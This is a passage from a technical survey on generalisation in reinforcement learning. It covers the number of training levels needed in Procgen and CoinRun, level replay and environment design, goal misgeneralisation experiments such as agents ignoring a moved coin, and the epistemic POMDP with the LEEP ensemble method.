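Two harder games also required memory. In one, the agent had to find coins scattered over platforms. The gap nearly closed at 6,400 levels, although scores on new levels kept rising with larger training sets. The other used the random mazes in which the agent sees only a 9×9 patch. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones. The gap was still about 1 point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000.

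### Sixteen games, and training scores that rise

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 16 games, including CoinRun. Their collection, Procgen, varies the layout, artwork and enemy locations. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on the training ones.

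Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as an Atari game presents them. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on whenever it completed one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the sequence revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so the training score falls. In many Procgen games, however, the training score rose once the set was large enough. In the platform game, it fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels.

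Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, and what an agent learns on the easy ones can help it get further on the hard ones. This only works if the learning carries over between levels, since a memorised route through an easy level is no help on a hard one. A larger set makes memorising less effective and includes more levels of intermediate difficulty.

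This is an interpretation of the curves, since Cobbe and colleagues did not vary the curriculum separately, but Justesen and colleagues did. Their generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which in some runs started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. In *Frogs*, agents trained this way won 57% of new levels at full difficulty, while agents trained at full difficulty throughout won none. In *Boulderdash*, a game of falling rocks, the agents never got past a difficulty of about 0.2 and ended up worse than those trained at full difficulty. A curriculum evidently helps only if the agent can progress through it. Even the successful *Frogs* agents won none of the levels designed by people.

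### Inside an overfitted policy

Kanagawa and Kaneko looked directly at what an overfitted agent does on an unfamiliar level, which these scores don't show. They used Rogue-Gym, a dungeon exploration game whose rooms and passages differ with every seed. The agent earns points for gold and for reaching the next floor. Some doors are hidden, and a search action may reveal them.

When trained on ten dungeons, most versions of PPO at first beat random play on 1,000 new dungeons. With more training, their scores on the new dungeons fell below those of random play, while their training scores kept improving.

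Kanagawa and Kaneko then placed one of these agents in an unfamiliar, fairly easy dungeon, with gold above it and the stairs to its right. Its probability of moving left was 85%, and of moving up 0.1%. It soon got stuck in a passage, and its average score over ten attempts was 0.6. An agent trained on 40 dungeons, with a penalty on large network weights, averaged 503.9 in the same dungeon.

The better agent had not learned to fetch gold in plain view either. It moved up with a probability of only 1% and tended to go down, but it often found the stairs and reached the fifth floor. The comparison covers a single dungeon and changes two things at once. In a separate test without the penalty, training on 40 dungeons stopped performance on new ones from declining but didn't improve it. Kanagawa and Kaneko don't report how often any agent searched for hidden doors.

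### Why the number differs between tasks

An agent can train on all 24 orders of four machines, which leaves no new order to generalise to. Most games have too many possible levels for an agent to train on them all. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can make about $10^8$ different levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty.

However, the number of possible levels doesn't determine how many an agent needs to train on. The largest CoinRun training set had 16,000 levels, or 0.0004% of the available seeds, and IMPALA solved new levels almost as often as familiar ones. The next move in CoinRun depends mostly on the few obstacles near the character, and 16,000 levels probably contain most of the obstacle arrangements that matter.

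*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) places games on a spectrum according to how much of the picture an agent must take in to choose an action. At one end are reactive games such as Procgen's *Dodgeball*, where the agent needs to see only its immediate surroundings. At the other are mazes, where it needs almost the whole picture because a wall at the far end can change which way it should turn now. The more information an agent has to combine for each decision, the more layouts it needs before it has seen enough combinations. The 9×9 mazes also required the agent to remember what it had already passed, which may be why agents needed so many more levels for them than for CoinRun.

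In *MazeExplorer*, Harries, Lee and colleagues trained agents to collect nine keys in three-dimensional mazes from the game *Doom*. Agents trained on a single map collected 5.3 keys on new maps of the same size, and agents trained on ten maps collected 8.2. But agents trained on one map with random starting points and key positions also collected 8.2. An untrained agent collected 2.3 keys by wandering, so the task rewards general roaming, and anything that prevents an agent from memorising one route seems to encourage roaming. On maps with sides twice as long, even the agents trained on ten maps collected only 4.2 keys.

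The reward matters too, even when the levels are identical. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) trained three kinds of agent to play *Super Mario Bros.*, all rewarded for making progress and finishing. The runner had no other reward, while the killer earned extra for defeating enemies and the collector for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows how many of 1,000 new levels each kind of agent finished in at least one of ten attempts.

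| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The runner stopped improving beyond 10,000 training levels, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. All agents trained for the same number of steps, so a larger set meant less practice on each level. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies may need more practice than running or collecting. They give no scores for the training levels, so the table shows how well the agents played new levels but not the gap between their scores on training and new levels.

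Studies of language-model agents have found a similar pattern of large early gains and smaller later ones. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from zero to almost 2,000.

How much an agent memorises also depends on how easily its network can tell the training levels apart. A distinctive background can identify a level, like the layout number in the box example. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) studied Procgen agents trained on 200 levels, using a simple linear classifier to identify the current level from the network's internal signals at a single moment of play. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

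Across the 16 games and several training methods, agents whose signals carried more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.6. Adding levels makes each one harder for a network of a given size to identify. That would explain why fewer levels are needed when they look alike, though the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

### Choosing the next level

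In the experiments that varied the number of CoinRun and Procgen levels, researchers sampled training levels uniformly, so each was equally likely to come up next. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead repeats the levels from which the agent seems to have the most to learn.

After each episode, their method gives the level a score for how far the critic's predictions of the return were from what happened. A level that the agent always solves gets a low score, because success is predictable, and so does one that it always fails. The highest scores go to levels that it sometimes solves. The method then ranks the levels by score and picks level $i$ for replay with probability

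$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which level $i$ last came up. The second term favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores are out of date. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both $\rho$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. The exponent is then 10, so the top-ranked level gets 99.9% of the first term and about 90% of all replays. A level stays at the top only until the critic learns to predict its returns.

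With 200 training levels per game, prioritised replay raised the average score on new levels by 28% over uniform sampling. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, but its size varied widely. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in *BigFish* but stayed at 5.5 in *Maze*. In a set of difficult grid mazes, agents that trained on 6,000 levels with prioritised replay did better on new levels than agents that sampled uniformly from all 4 billion, which is the clearest sign that the order of levels can matter more than their number.

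Garcin and colleagues suggest that prioritised replay narrows the generalisation gap because it stops training on levels where the critic's error is very low. To predict the exact return on a particular level, the critic has to recognise that level, so a very low error can be a sign of memorisation. With prioritised replay, their classifier's accuracy at identifying levels fell from 49% to 35%. Replaying the levels that were hardest to identify lowered it to 19% and gave the smallest gap, but those agents learned so little in training that they scored worst on new levels.

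#### Designing levels for the agent

Level replay works with whatever the generator happens to produce. Environment design goes further by also controlling what the generator makes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, which trains two agents and a level designer together. The designer earns its reward from the difference between the agents' returns, called the regret:

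$$\text{regret} = V(\text{second agent}) - V(\text{first agent})$$

An impossible maze is no use to the designer, because both agents fail and the regret is zero. The designer has to find mazes that the second agent can solve but the first can't yet.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) took a simpler approach, generating mazes at random and using replay to pick out the useful ones. On unfamiliar mazes, its agents did better after 250 million training steps than PAIRED agents did after 3 billion. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to levels that already have high regret, so the levels gradually become more complex. On a very large maze, its agents succeeded more than twice as often as those of the next best method. TRACED (2025) matched or exceeded ACCEL's results in half the training time.

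Designed levels can drift away from the ones the agent will eventually face. Garcin and colleagues found that this happened with existing design methods, and that agents trained with those methods did poorly on the intended levels as a result. Their own method learns what the intended levels look like from a sample, then generates similar ones. On new levels, its agents scored 1.2 times as high as those trained with the next best method.

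### Getting more from a few hundred levels

When more levels aren't available, designers can try to make memorising harder. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tested four standard remedies from supervised learning on 500 CoinRun levels: a penalty on large weights, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside it) and covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles. Each improved scores on new levels. Combining all but dropout was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

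Randomness in the actions helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded it for keeping its choices varied. Randomness didn't stop agents from memorising everything in the grid mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, but the rewards in those mazes were scrambled, so the agents had nothing general to learn instead.

The remedies don't transfer reliably to other games. In Rogue-Gym, the penalty on large weights helped most, but batch normalisation made the agents worse and a larger network improved them only slightly.

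More recently, Horsch and colleagues changed how the network processes the picture. They used an attention network, which divides the picture into regions and lets each region draw on information from the others. Their version learns to cut most of these connections, with a target of keeping 5% of the possible paths from the picture to the decision. In the first layer, whether a connection is kept depends only on the two regions it joins, so a strange background elsewhere can't affect it.

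The table compares it with a standard network on five Procgen games. Both trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The random-play scores come from a different study, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), which did not include *Maze*.

| Game | Random play, new levels | Standard network, training levels | Standard network, new levels | Sparse attention, training levels | Sparse attention, new levels |
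|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | 0.8 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 26.5 | 21.6 |
| *Dodgeball* | 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.3 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| *Heist* | 3.2 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| *Maze* | not measured | 9.3 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

Sparse attention multiplied the score on new levels by five in *Dodgeball* and by nine in *BigFish*. In *Maze*, where the agent can safely ignore little information, it solved nearly all the training levels, but its score on new ones rose by less than a point.

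The thresholds of 4,000 levels for CoinRun and 10,000 for Procgen date from 2018 and 2019 and apply to the networks of that time. They are probably too high for a network like this one on the reactive games. Horsch and colleagues always trained on 200 levels, so their results don't give new thresholds, and 200 is still far too few for some games, such as *Maze* and *Heist*.

*Heist*, where the agent must collect keys to open locks, also shows why a score needs a reference point. The standard network scored 2.0 on new levels, which is lower than Keshari's figure for random play. Keshari's own agents scored 2.9 on them, statistically indistinguishable from random play, and further training raised their scores only on the training levels. Some reported improvements on this game may therefore be from worse than random to about random.

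Keshari found that how an agent picks its actions in the test can matter just as much. The tester can sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In *Miner*, a digging game, the same agents scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.2. Nine of 11 published Procgen programs that test on new levels sample actions without making that choice explicit in the code that runs the test.

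### Starting from a single layout

Sometimes a designer has only one training environment but knows the equations behind it. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use those equations to estimate what would have happened in a slightly different one. Suppose an agent trains on a pendulum with gravity $c_0$, and the rule $f(s,a,c)$ gives the next state for any gravity $c$. Each time the agent observes a next state $s'$, the method also computes

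$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

adjusts the reward in a similar way and trains the agent as if it had experienced gravity $c$. Chapman and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the estimated values grows with the square of the change in $c$, so the method is accurate for small changes.

In tests with a pendulum and two simulated running robots, the method did about as well in most conditions as training in environments that actually varied. But when one robot had to run faster than about 2.6 units of speed, the agent trained without the method did best.

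The agent must also be able to observe the context, and the environment must change smoothly as the context changes. Gravity and friction meet the second condition, but the positions of walls and exits don't. In the T-maze, no small adjustment moves the exit from west to east, so the designer would still have to build the second maze.

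## Varied levels with the coin always in the same place

Training on many CoinRun levels stops an agent from relying on a memorised route, but the standard generator always puts the coin at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Rotating the layouts doesn't change this, so the agent can still rely on the coin's position.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always in the same place. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The result was consistent across ten random seeds.

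Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. The overfitted Rogue-Gym agent failed differently, by getting stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

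Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had instead learned to predict the highest return just before the wall, and its predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

### Two rules with the same reward

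Compare two policies, one that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end of the level. In every level that the standard generator can make, the coin is at the end, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{end}}; C) = J(\pi_{\text{coin}}; C) \quad \text{for every set } C \text{ of such levels.}$$

The reward therefore does not favour either policy during training. The equation also holds for held-out levels from the same generator, so both policies have the same test score and the same generalisation gap. The IMPALA agents that closed the ordinary gap after training on several thousand levels may have ignored the coin entirely.

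Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to learn first). Langosco and colleagues suspect that agents learn "move right" in CoinRun because it is the simpler rule.

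More levels of the same kind don't help, since the two rules lead to the same behaviour in all of them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a pool of about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. Their agents also ran past a coin in the middle of a level. The agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so when they did hit the coin, it was probably by accident.

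Running to the end of every level because the coin is always there is nearly the opposite of memorising levels. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a network can overfit to images. It may keep too many features, including irrelevant ones such as the background, and then treat similar situations as unrelated, or it may keep too few, retaining only those that happened to accompany reward in training. Training on more levels makes the background less useful for predicting reward, but it doesn't make the coin more useful to an agent that already reaches it by running to the end.

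Hüyük and colleagues measure the loss from missing features as

$$R_{\text{rec}}(\rho_0) = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the part of the network that turns the picture into features, $\pi$ is the part that chooses actions from those features, and $V$ is the expected return. If the features leave out the coin, no $\pi$ can steer towards it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that this happens in CoinRun. They let an agent ask for help when it was uncertain. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, then chose the next action. The first agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had missed the coin.

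Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the picture requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features requested help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges. This indirect evidence suggests that the agent's features contain little or nothing about the coin. If so, a warning system based on those features could not detect that the coin had moved.

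### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels reduced the failures to roughly a third, and larger shares reduced them further. In an earlier version of the study, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues tried shares of 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%.

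It is surprising that 2% had such a large effect, because the reward at stake is tiny. Suppose that an agent running to the end still hits 59% of the moved coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues. An agent that always got the coin would then earn only

$$0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 \approx 0.08$$

more per episode, out of a possible 10.

Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random within only the last 20% of each level, and those agents could find it anywhere.

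Agents needed more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variation agents needed in three simple maze games. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible at the substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, and still do badly at the real one. When levels were sampled at random, about 10% had to be distinguishing in a game with cheese in a corner and in another with keys and chests. About 1% was enough in the third game,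 where the substitute goal was a dish that usually held the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy within that margin follows the substitute goal in every level. Training could therefore end with such a policy, but the theorem doesn't show how likely this is.

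### When the random seed decides

Moving the coin tests whether an agent has learned to seek the coin or its usual position. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether agents follow an object's colour or its shape. They trained agents to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, apparently following its colour.

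In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the reason. They noticed that the comparison hadn't been quite fair, because the agents saw a shrunken picture in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

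Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. The researchers then tested all the agents on the same 1,000 held-out mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the researchers made the line green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

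The likely explanation is that computers store a picture as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore succeed using either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a black background, then gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, with many showing no strong preference. Their preference between red and green accounted for 56% of the variation in how the same agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line.

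The colour channels can't fully explain the agents' preferences. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel would have no reason to prefer the line. Shape probably matters to some agents. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek think may reflect a preference for lines.

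They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Training ten such agents would give about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape. The results still show that repeating a training run with a new seed can change what an agent looks for. Testing on more held-out mazes with a yellow line would not reveal the change, because going to the yellow line is correct in all of them.

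### What a permutation scheme leaves out

Designers who choose what to rotate are in effect choosing which features should not matter. Becker and colleagues reordered their machines, which treated position as irrelevant for every machine except the entry machine, which never moved. An agent that had learned to attack whatever was in that place would have done as well, in training and on the held-out orders, as one that recognised the entry machine by its properties.

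To find such a shortcut, a tester has to change something that the training generator keeps fixed. The change can be easy to make, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, but the tester has to think of it first.

Designers could try to list all such features and vary them during training. This works for the features on the list, and the agent doesn't need to train on every combination. If the generator chooses the coin's position, the wall colour and the number of enemies independently, the agent can't reliably use one as a proxy for another.

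But the list may leave out the feature that matters. Someone worried about colour and shape might not have thought of the red and green channels. The fixed feature may not even be part of the layout; it could be the length of an episode. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Picking up a shield earned no reward, but a shield destroyed the next monster that attacked. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

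Varying a feature can also remove information that the agent should use. If the arrow in the T-maze pointed in a random direction, agents would correctly learn to ignore it. A designer therefore has to know which regularities will hold outside training. In the keys-and-chests game of Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and picking up every one was a good strategy. When mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though they didn't need them all.

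Some of the search can be automated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ACCEL and a form of prioritised level replay, both of which favoured levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so these methods repeat the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In the corner game, all the versions tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed about 10%. The best version, a form of ACCEL that could calculate the highest possible return in each level, worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

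Without that calculation, ACCEL had to estimate the highest return from past attempts, and it did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests game. All the methods also require a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

If the generator never produced a distinguishing level, the methods had none to repeat. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random edits could create one, so someone still had to let those edits change the cheese's position.

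## The zookeeper and the image-guessing game

The agents that ran past the coin had trained on levels where the coin's position never mattered. Agents can also fail when the new layouts come from the same generator as the training layouts and each observation shows everything they need. Ghosh and colleagues explain this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited.

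The robot can look through the windows of the enclosures until it spots the otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they live. The map is always right, and with practice the robot learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. Training therefore favours the map, which leads the robot to the otters 100% of the time, compared with 95% for looking through windows.

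In a new zoo the map is just as accurate, but the robot may misread it. If it reads a share $m$ of new maps correctly, peeking is better whenever $m < 0.95$. With $m = 0.8$, the policy that was best in every training zoo fails in one new zoo out of five, while peeking fails in one out of twenty. The training score doesn't reflect this, because the robot makes no mistakes on the maps it trained with.

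Unlike the layout number in the box example, the map is a clue that means the same thing everywhere, so more training zoos would raise $m$. Above 0.95, the map becomes the better choice. A robot that knew when it was unsure would do better still. If it could tell which 80% of new maps it had read correctly and peeked in the other zoos, it would succeed in $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 99\%$ of all new zoos. But once the robot has learned its training maps, it is never unsure in the training zoos, so training gives it no reason to learn when to peek.

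### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is correct or has made 20 guesses.

They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. To rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, they filled its replay buffer beforehand with every possible guess for every picture. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, and a wrong guess changes neither the picture nor the estimates. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it therefore makes the same guess 20 times in a row.

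Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN with two variants. One made the same first guess as DQN and then guessed at random. The other used a classifier trained on the same pictures and tried the labels in order, from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than DQN on new ones. The random variant gives the cleaner comparison because its first guess comes from the same network as DQN's.

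If an agent's first guess is wrong for one new picture in five, repeating that guess loses an average of 4 points per picture, and switching to random guesses loses about 1.8. An agent that eliminates wrong guesses misses at most nine times on any picture, so it loses at most 1.8 points on average and usually much less. In ordinary image classification the agent would get only one guess, and the three methods would differ only in how often that guess was right.

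### A picture with three possible labels

An invented example shows what the best guesser should do. Suppose that, based on all the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a T-shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. The table gives the expected number of wrong guesses, again with a limit of 20.

| Policy | If a T-shirt | If a coat | If a dress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "T-shirt" | 0 | 20 | 20 | 8.0 |
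| Guess at random, all three equally often | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Guess at random, favouring likelier labels | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Eliminate, starting with the likeliest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent in the third row guesses "T-shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. These proportions come from a formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive for agents that can't remember their earlier guesses. If the agent guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and that label is right, it misses $1/\pi(y) - 1$ times on average when there is no limit. With $p(y)$ as the chance that $y$ is right, the policy with the fewest expected misses is

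$$\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}.$$

The agent knows the label of each training picture, so it loses no points whether it always guesses the most likely label or works by elimination. Because both strategies earn the same reward, training can't favour elimination. Guessing at random loses points on training pictures, so training removes that strategy, although it would have saved at least six points on the uncertain picture.

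### The epistemic POMDP

The 60%, 30% and 10% reflect the agent's uncertainty. The picture has one right label, but many labelling rules fit all the training pictures perfectly and disagree about this one. Ghosh and colleagues define a task based on this kind of uncertainty and call it the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge).

Let $D$ be the training data and $M$ an environment consistent with it. In the guessing game, each $M$ is a complete labelling rule that covers every picture, including those the agent has never seen. Starting from a prior, which says how likely each environment was before training, the data give an updated probability $P(M \mid D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one $M$ with this probability and keeps it until the end. The agent sees the state $s$ as usual, but nobody tells it which $M$ it is in. Its average return is

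$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected return on new layouts.

The T-maze was partially observable because its walls hid the exit. Here the agent sees the whole picture but doesn't know how the environment will respond to a guess until it makes one. A wrong guess of "T-shirt" rules out every labelling rule that labels the picture a T-shirt, which raises the chance of a coat from 30% to 75%.

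### What the best policy may have to do

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy with no memory and no randomness. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for new layouts generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. An agent without memory may have to act at random, like the guesser in the third row of the table.

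It may also have to take actions that are wrong in every possible environment. One of the paper's proofs uses two equally likely environments and three actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch 1" earns 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, and "switch 2" does the reverse. Either switch earns −0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should stay, even though staying isn't the best action in either environment. An agent with memory and enough time should instead try one switch, at an average loss of 0.5, to learn which switch earns 1, and then keep using that one.

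Inspecting a box in the four-box example is the same kind of action as peeking in the zookeeper example. Inspecting loses a point in each individual layout, but it is still part of the best policy when the prize moves. An agent that learns only what is best in each training layout cannot learn to inspect or peek.

A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment and still be a poor choice. Suppose switching earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −199 in the rest, while staying earns 0. Always switching averages −1 per step, and tossing a coin between the two averages −0.5.

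#### Why more randomness is no general cure

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Ghosh and colleagues show that this bonus can fail badly because it encourages randomness everywhere, even where the agent has no uncertainty about the best action. Their example is a tree of left and right turns, with the goal at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. If the agent ends in the wrong place, it returns to the top.

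Without memory, the best policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so it reaches the goal in half of its attempts. With 20 turns, an agent that also goes the wrong way 10% of the time at each later turn succeeds in only

$$0.5 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 7\%$$

of its attempts. An agent with no randomness at all is worse off in one way, since it takes the same path every time and never finds the goal if it is on the other side.

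Some randomness can still be better than none. Keshari's *Miner* agents did far better on new levels when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most likely one. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' account of maze agents, which walk into a wall, see the same picture again and repeat the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an entropy bonus gives the right amount of randomness in certain simple tasks, but only for one particular prior.

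### Memory without uncertainty

If the best policy needs memory, one possible remedy is to give the agent some. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis with further results from the same project, reports a test of this on four Procgen games. A recurrent network processed each episode and learned to predict which training level the agent was in, and the agent received the network's internal summary along with the picture. The network identified the level correctly more than 99% of the time, but on new levels the agents did no better than ordinary PPO. In *Maze*, for example, they scored 5.25 and PPO scored 5.11.

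Memory wasn't useful in those levels because the picture already showed the whole maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, made it useful by hiding the walls and the goal, so that an agent could find a wall only by trying to walk through it. After training on 128 such mazes, a recurrent agent solved 85% of them but did about as well as random play on new ones. Zisselman and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the agent to use its bumps into walls to work out which of the 128 mazes it was in. Gathering information for this kind of environment recognition doesn't help in a maze outside the set.

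### LEEP

For a large game nobody can list the environments consistent with the training data, let alone calculate their probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use an approximation called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies on slightly different sets of levels and treats their disagreements as a sign of uncertainty. With four policies, it works as follows:

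1. It makes four sets of levels by drawing at random from the training levels, putting each one back after drawing it. Some levels come up twice and others not at all, so 200 draws from 200 levels give about 127 different ones.
2. Each policy plays levels from its own set and learns from them with PPO.
3. For each action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. This is the combined policy.
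4. Each policy pays a penalty for differing from the combined policy, so it has to balance its own return against agreement with the others.
5. In the test, the agent follows the combined policy.

In symbols, the combined policy and the loss that policy $i$ minimises are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}, \qquad L_i = L_i^{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)\big],$$

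where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

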